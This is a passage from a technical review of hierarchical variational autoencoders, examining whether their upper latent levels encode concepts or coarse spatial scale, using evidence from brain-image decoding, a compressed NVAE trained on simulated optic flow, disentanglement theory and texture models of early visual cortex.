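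But blending should preserve whatever the blended photographs have in common. If one latent variable in VDVAE stood for "giraffe" regardless of the giraffe's position, a blend of giraffe photographs would keep a high value for that variable while their different layouts blurred together. The CLIP features were predicted from the same recordings with the same kind of regression, and they did preserve the type of object. The result is some evidence that VDVAE's upper levels lack simple, position-independent variables for objects. They could still encode objects in a more complicated way that a linear blend destroys, or the decoder could fail to use a correct "giraffe" value when it conflicts with the other groups.

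Shirakawa and colleagues also bypassed the regression by giving the decoder the true VDVAE latent values of the target photographs. The resulting pictures closely resembled the targets, while images generated from the true CLIP features differed considerably from them. VDVAE's latent values therefore contain enough information for a viewer to recognise the objects, but this doesn't mean that they encode objects as such. A viewer could also recognise the objects from a copy of the pixels, and Brain-Diffuser keeps more than seven latent values for each of the 12,288 pixel values in a 64×64 colour image.

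The same check makes the other two explanations less likely, although Shirakawa and colleagues judged the results by eye. If they used the same 31 layers as Brain-Diffuser, correct upper layers can still produce a recognisable picture at 64×64 resolution with the lower layers sampled from the prior. The prior may still do worse when the regression gives it an unnatural blend.

Low resolution could also reduce the high-level scores even if people could still recognise the objects, since networks trained on sharp photographs may respond poorly to blurred ones. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) tested a fixed classifier on 19,962 face photographs after removing fine detail. Some attributes, especially whether the face was male, remained more predictable than others. The paper cautions that this measures the classifier's response to filtered pictures, not the scale of the attribute in isolation.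 A simple check for Brain-Diffuser would be to shrink the original photographs to 64×64, enlarge them again and score them in the same way as the reconstructions.

CLIP's advantage may depend on the dataset. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the captions in the Natural Scenes Dataset form only about 40 clusters, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, with considerable overlap between training and test photographs. When they removed a whole cluster from training, the predicted CLIP features often could not be used to identify that cluster for any of its test photographs. On another dataset, with no categories shared between training and test images, Brain-Diffuser produced realistic but wrong pictures, even for simple geometric shapes. The "meaning" that CLIP adds may therefore be closer to a choice among categories seen in training. The overlap may also help the layouts, because many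 test photographs are composed much like training photographs.

Ozcelik and VanRullen also compared the regression weights across brain regions. Early visual areas had relatively larger weights for VDVAE's latent variables, and areas that respond to faces, words, places and bodies had relatively larger weights for CLIP features. This fits the division between layout and meaning. But the comparison combined all 31 layers, and 90% of their variables are on the 16×16 and 32×32 grids. The 1×1 grid has only 32 of the 91,168 variables, so it could follow the opposite pattern without affecting the result. Repeating the analysis for each grid would show whether the face and place areas matter more for the coarser grids.

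### Keeping or replacing VDVAE

Later brain-decoding systems use VDVAE in the same role or replace it. *FreqSelect* keeps the 31-layer first stage but filters each training photograph before VDVAE encodes it. The filter splits the photograph into as many as 16 bands of spatial frequency, from broad patterns to fine detail, and learns a weight for how much of each band to keep. During training, the weights of the low frequencies rose and those of the high frequencies fell. The paper reports better low- and high-level scores, and describes VDVAE as limited in capturing semantic content.

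The learned weights may be weaker evidence about the brain than they appear, because FreqSelect trains the filter and the regression together to reduce the error in predicting the latent values of the filtered photograph. Removing fine detail can make those values easier to predict even if the brain recordings contain information about that detail.

Other systems obtain the layout without VDVAE. *BrainCognizer* (2025) uses a VAE decoder to produce an image with blurred colours and contours, which Versatile Diffusion then refines. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from CLIP's caption features and the latent values of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, then adjusts both until the image's features match those predicted for CLIP's shallower layers. Those features supply position, orientation and size, so CLIP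 can provide layout as well as meaning, depending on the layer.

The first stage thus doesn't seem to need a deep hierarchy, though VDVAE may work better than a single-level VAE. In Ozcelik and VanRullen's comparison, Brain-Diffuser scored 94.2% on a two-way test of early features in an image classifier, while an earlier system that used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder scored 83.0%. The two systems also used different diffusion models and CLIP features, so the difference can't be attributed to VDVAE alone.

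Some systems have no separate layout stage. *Dynadiff* (2025) decodes images in a single stage, and *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) conditions a diffusion model directly on brain activity, arguing that intermediate features can hide how each brain area affects the image. For the same reason, Brain-Diffuser's final images are weak evidence about VDVAE's individual levels.

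### Classifying objects from the latent values

A more decisive test would be to encode labelled photographs with VDVAE and train a separate classifier on each level's latent values to name the objects. The result would not depend on the brain recordings, the regression or the decoder. Nobody appears to have published such a test for VDVAE or NVAE.

In principle, naming an object takes very little information. Xiao and Bamler derive an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy by summing the KL terms from the top group down to the level the classifier uses. For 1,000 equally common classes, their formula allows 90% accuracy with about 8.5 bits. VDVAE encodes a 64×64 ImageNet photograph in about 43,000 bits, so even a small top level could have room for the class.

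But training gives the model little reason to put the class there. Similarly, *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that diffusion models often neglect class labels because a label accounts for so little of an image's information. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) reports that the latent values of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 became more useful for classification between 100 and 1,000 epochs, while its likelihood improved by only about 0.2 bits per dimension. The result of a test on VDVAE could therefore depend on how long the model had trained, even among versions with similar likelihoods.

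A single-level VAE can reconstruct images well even though its latent values are poor inputs for a linear classifier. In *RePack then Refine* (2025), a linear classifier using a standard VAE's latent values chose the correct one of 1,000 ImageNet classes 0.85% of the time, where guessing would give 0.1%. With features from DINOv3, a network trained to produce general-purpose image features, accuracy was 82.56%. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) also reports very poor linear classification from the latent values of Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. If VDVAE's upper levels scored far higher than these single-level VAEs while its lower levels did not, that would be good evidence that the hierarchy separates meaning from detail.

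The two-level VAEs that Xiao and Bamler trained on CIFAR-10 show a modest difference in that direction. A flexible classifier reached a best accuracy of 53.15% from the upper level and 45.60% from the lower. But high accuracy from an upper level could reflect large, simple cues, such as the blue background behind most aeroplanes.

*SetVAE* (2021) suggests a way to measure identity and layout separately. It trains a hierarchical VAE on images of two handwritten digits, represented as sets of points, and then trains simple classifiers to predict the digits' identities and positions from each layer. It reports accuracy on the same data used to train the classifiers, so a similar test on VDVAE should measure accuracy on separate images.

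Varying the digits' size would let the same design compare the concept and scale readings. An investigator could train VDVAE on 64×64 pictures containing digits 16 or 32 pixels wide, then find the smallest grid from which a classifier can identify them. A 16-pixel digit is two cells wide on the 8×8 grid, and a 32-pixel digit is two cells wide on the 4×4 grid. As with the smile in the smaller face photographs, doubling a digit's size should move its identity from the 8×8 grid to the 4×4 grid only if levels encode spatial scales. The investigator should also train a classifier on the pictures themselves, shrunk to each grid size. If digits are no easier to identify from a level than from a shrunken picture, that level provides no evidence of a concept.

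## Compressed NVAE: matching latent variables to known causes of motion

Testing whether a level encodes a concept requires labels. A simulator can supply a complete list of the factors that produced each example, which photographs lack. In *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023) trained a modified NVAE on simulated patterns of motion, then looked in its latent variables for the eleven known numbers that completely determine each pattern.

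### Eleven causes of a flow pattern

The training data are optic flow fields, which describe how a scene moves across the retina. Each field is a 17×17 grid of horizontal and vertical speeds, or 578 numbers. The simulated observer moves relative to a wall while looking at a fixed point on it, and a single object moves independently. Two of the eleven factors give the fixation point, three the observer's velocity, and six the object's position and velocity. A field captures one instant and has no colour, lighting or surface texture.

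Suppose a point lies at distance z along the line of gaze and x to the right of it, and moves relative to the eye with velocities ẋ and ż. Its horizontal speed across the retina, in radians per second, is

$$\dot\alpha_x=\frac{\dot x z-\dot z x}{z^2+x^2}$$

An observer one metre from a wall walks straight towards it at 1 metre per second, looking straight ahead. The centre of the wall stays still on the retina, while a point half a metre to the right drifts outward at 0.4 radians per second. If an object at that point also moves right at 0.5 metres per second, its image drifts at 0.8 radians per second. To recover the object's own velocity, a model has to separate out the half of this motion that comes from the observer, which vision scientists call flow parsing. When the observer looks to one side, the eye also rotates to keep the fixation point still on the retina, which changes the flow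 everywhere.

### One vector in place of a grid

An NVAE group with 20 latent variables per cell on an 8×8 grid has 1,280 variables. Vafaii and colleagues replaced the grid of variables in each group with a single vector of 20. Before sampling, a filter as wide as the grid combines the features from every position. After sampling, a learned layer expands the 20 numbers into patterns that cover the grid. The model has 3 groups at the 2×2 scale, 6 at 4×4 and 12 at 8×8, for a total of 21 groups and 420 latent variables. Vafaii calculates in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* that an NVAE with the same groups would have 17,520 latent variables, about thirty times the number of input values.

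In an ordinary NVAE, each latent variable corresponds to one location, so an object on the left involves different variables from the same object on the right. Each variable in the compressed model covers the whole field, so the variables' values have to encode the object's position. This suits the experiment because the simulator also describes position with numbers.

Compression also lets a latent variable at the 8×8 scale alter all 64 cells at once. The grid size still limits how fine a pattern the variable can add directly, but it no longer confines the variable's effect to a small part of the field.

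### Decoding the factors

Vafaii and colleagues fitted a linear regression from each model's latent values to each factor, then tested it on separate flow fields. They scored each model by R², the share of a factor's variation that the regression predicts, averaged over all eleven factors.

| Input to the regression | Groups | Number of values | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed NVAE | 21 | 420 | 0.898 |
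| NVAE | 11 | 440 | 0.639 |
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 420 | 0.548 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, no KL term | 1 | 420 | 0.477 |
| Compressed hierarchy, no KL term | 21 | 420 | 0.456 |
| Principal components of the flow | – | 420 | 0.236 |
| Raw flow | – | 578 | 0.235 |

The ordinary VAE missed the object-related factors, and the flow fields it generated contained no objects. The compressed NVAE recovered the fixation point almost perfectly and was the only model to capture the object's position and velocity reliably.

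The gap between the compressed and uncompressed NVAE is weaker evidence for compression than it looks, because the models differ in depth as well as in the kind of latent variable they use. To cut the uncompressed model to 440 latent variables, Vafaii reduced it to 11 groups with one variable per cell. This left it with about half the depth of the compressed model, which Vafaii expected to hurt it. Running the regression on the full NVAE with 17,520 variables would show how much compression itself helps.

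The hierarchy, which Vafaii and colleagues credit for the improvement, helped decoding only in models that also had to infer distributions and match them to a prior. Among their autoencoders, which have no KL term, the hierarchical version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The ordinary VAE is also at a disadvantage because all its latent variables are at the 2×2 scale. A VAE with independent groups at all three scales, like Zhao and colleagues' ladder, would show how much of the benefit comes from finer grids and how much from making each group depend on those above it.

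Vafaii trained the compressed model with different values of β, the weight on the KL term, and found no relationship between the training bound and decodability. Reconstruction error tracked decodability much more closely, with a correlation of −0.91, but in the ordinary VAE that correlation was only 0.10.

### Objects at the top, self-motion at the bottom

Vafaii and colleagues estimated the mutual information between every factor and every latent variable to see where the compressed model stored each factor. Information about the object was mostly in the 2×2 groups at the top, and information about the observer's motion was mostly in the 8×8 groups at the bottom. Information about the fixation point appeared at all three scales. The ordinary VAE had no comparable clusters.

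This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the scale reading, since the object covers part of the field while the observer's motion affects all of it. The result shows that a hierarchy without local latent variables need not put the most widespread factors at the top. However, the compressed model's bottom groups can affect the whole field, so we can't infer that NVAE or VDVAE would arrange these factors in the same way.

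Leeb and colleagues' criterion for ladder models may explain the order better. For a given fixation point, the flow of the wall is a weighted sum of three fixed patterns, one for each component of the observer's velocity, which a late layer could easily add. Moving an object changes which parts of the field it covers, and this effect is much less linear, so it may need more layers. However, the fixation point also affects the flow nonlinearly, and the model did not encode it only at the top.

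In a second analysis, Vafaii found the single latent variable with the strongest linear correlation to each factor. Most of these variables were at the 8×8 scale, but those for the object's horizontal position, distance, vertical velocity and depth velocity were at 4×4. None was at 2×2, where the mutual information analysis had found most of the information about the object. The two measures can disagree because mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships, and Vafaii considers it the better guide to the overall organisation.

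Both analyses used posterior means, so a variable at the 8×8 scale might track the object's height only because a 2×2 group had supplied that information. Repeating the analyses with standardised offsets from the prior would show where the information first enters.

When Vafaii varied one latent variable at the 2×2 scale, the object moved up or down the field, which supports the idea that a top-level variable can control an object. In some scenes the object's apparent velocity also changed, as expected, because the observer's own motion contributes a different amount at each position.

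These results support the concept reading for this model better than pictures of aligned faces do for NVAE, because the true causes are known from the simulator. The task is also much easier than modeling photographs, since eleven causes fully determine a flow field, while most of the information in a photograph is fine detail.

### How nearly one latent variable tracks one factor

To test for disentanglement, Vafaii and colleagues shuffled one latent variable's values at a time across flow fields and measured how much worse the regression predicted each factor. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of variable i's importance that goes to factor j. Its disentanglement score is

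$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{11}P_{ij}\log_{11}P_{ij}$$

A variable scores 1 if it matters for only one factor, 0.71 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all eleven. A corresponding score, completeness, measures how few variables each factor depends on. It is fairly lenient, since a factor that depends equally on 20 of the 420 variables still scores 0.50.

The compressed NVAE did better than the other models on disentanglement, completeness and decodability over a broad range of β. Some of its latent variables nearly matched individual causes of motion one to one. The variables that best matched the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the fixation point had correlations of −0.91 and 0.87 with them, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 in the ordinary VAE.

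The disentanglement score depends on how the experimenter describes the factors. One variable carried information about all three components of the observer's velocity and scored only about 0.38, the same as if its information were spread evenly over more than four factors. Vafaii then described the same velocity by its speed and direction. The variable encoded only speed, and its score rose to about 0.81. Speed is at least as natural a concept as velocity along one axis, so the low score came from the choice of factors. Nobody has a definitive list of factors for photographs.

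### What data alone cannot determine

Locatello and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Unsupervised learning cannot guarantee disentangled latent variables without assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂, describe sideways and upward motion. Define two new ones:

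$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that first converts them back to z₁ and z₂ produces the same flow fields with the same frequencies. But a purely sideways movement now changes both variables. Someone with only the flow fields cannot tell which pair the simulator used, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

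The theorem shows that any model whose prior makes two or more latent variables independent has infinitely many alternatives that generate the same data. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that the proof constructs alternatives in which changing one original variable changes all the new ones.

The groups in the compressed NVAE depend on one another, so its prior doesn't meet that condition directly. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes this limit but says a similar result should hold for other priors. For a hierarchy of Gaussian groups, we can get around the limit by describing each latent variable by its standardised offset. All 420 offsets are independent standard normal variables under the prior, so the theorem applies to them if the decoder may be any function.

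The compressed NVAE succeeds because of assumptions built into its design and data. The groups enter at different depths, which makes it hard for the network to mix a top variable with a bottom one without changing what it generates. The encoder treats the variables within a group as independent given the flow field and the groups above, so training also tends to penalize combinations whose uncertainties are correlated. The simulator varies the factors independently and gives them distinct effects on the flow. Although training was unsupervised, Vafaii used the known factors to choose β for the decoding comparison, picking the value with the best score for each architecture.

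The theorem is a stronger objection to disentanglement than to the claim that a level encodes a concept. Rotating the variables within one group doesn't change their combined information, and a linear regression on the whole group would predict the factors equally well. Only a transformation that mixes groups could move a concept to another level.

### From motion neurons to texture

Vafaii and colleagues also used the latent values to predict the activity of 141 neurons in area MT, a motion-sensitive part of the macaque visual cortex. The best compressed NVAE reached an average correlation of 0.517 and the best ordinary VAE 0.509, both about twice the previous best of 0.251. They attribute part of this gain to training the new models on flow patterns, which the monkeys also saw, whereas the earlier network learned from video. The hierarchy made a clearer difference to the number of latent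 variables needed to predict each neuron, with the compressed NVAE needing significantly fewer than the ordinary VAE at 15 of the 16 values of β.

For natural images, the closest test comes from models of V1 and V2, the first two areas of the visual cortex. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular positions and angles, while V2 neurons are also sensitive to texture. In *Hierarchical semantic compression predicts texture selectivity in early vision*, Bányai, Nagy and Orbán (2019) trained a small ladder VAE on 16×16 patches of natural photographs, with 20 latent variables in the lower level and 5 in the upper. The lower level was better for identifying a particular texture image, and the upper level for identifying its family.

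They then retrained the model on textures and generated images from each level. Keeping the lower level's values reproduced the same image with different pixel noise, while keeping only the upper level's values produced new examples of the same texture. This is what one would expect if the upper level encodes a category and the lower level encodes a particular instance.

*Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* (2025) repeated the test with a larger model and better controls. Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues trained a two-level VAE on 40×40 natural image patches, then tested it on synthetic images from 15 texture families. They matched the families' simpler statistics so that a linear classifier could not identify an image's family from its pixels. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

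| Model | Accuracy from lower level | Accuracy from upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down encoder | 19.4% | 87.6% |
| Bottom-up encoder | 9.3% | 91.5% |
| Top-down encoder, untrained | 28.5% | 8.2% |

The model had no texture labels during training. The untrained version did not produce the same result, so the network's structure alone does not explain it. The order in which the encoder infers the levels made little difference. For comparison, an image classifier trained with labels reached 97.7% from a layer just above its edge detectors.

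The design nevertheless builds in part of the division. The decoder turns the lower level into pixels with a single linear step, so Csikor and colleagues expected that a linear classifier would not find texture families there. Only the upper level has a nonlinear network between it and the image. This made the upper level the more likely place for texture, though the design did not require the model to learn texture.

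Much of the lower level's texture information came from the upper level, as can also happen in NVAE's lower groups. Replacing the upper level's inferred values with samples from its prior reduced the lower level's accuracy from 19.4% to 9.9%.

The upper level also affects what the encoder infers where the image provides no direct evidence. Csikor and colleagues used a Kanizsa square, an illusion in which four notched discs suggest edges that are not there. Lower-level variables' responses to the illusory edges averaged 70% of the strength of their responses to real ones, compared with 23% when the discs faced other directions. In a stricter test on nine variables, the response to the illusory edges was no longer significant when the upper level's values came from the prior.

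Textures can help separate the effects of meaning and size, because scrambling an image's phase preserves the strength of the pattern at every spatial frequency but destroys how the patterns line up. The upper level's texture-sensitive variables responded roughly 5% more strongly to intact textures than to scrambled ones, while the lower level's variables responded less strongly to intact ones. The upper level's difference is small, but spatial frequency alone cannot explain it, since scrambling should then have left the responses unchanged.

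The upper level was also much less sensitive to the details of individual images. The variance of its variables between families was about twice the variance within them, whereas the lower level's ratio was only 0.064. Recordings from macaque V2 and V1 showed a similar contrast. Csikor and colleagues randomly rotated the upper level's variables before making this comparison, so the result does not depend on any single variable representing a texture.

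A texture family is a simpler concept than a face's identity or an object's class, and these models have only two levels and no latent grids. Csikor and colleagues also suspect that the small patches limited what the upper level could learn, because more complex features may extend over larger areas. If so, size and complexity would tend to increase together in natural images, even in a model with no grid to link them. Training the same two-level model on patches of several sizes would show whether the upper level still encodes texture or starts to encode larger structures.
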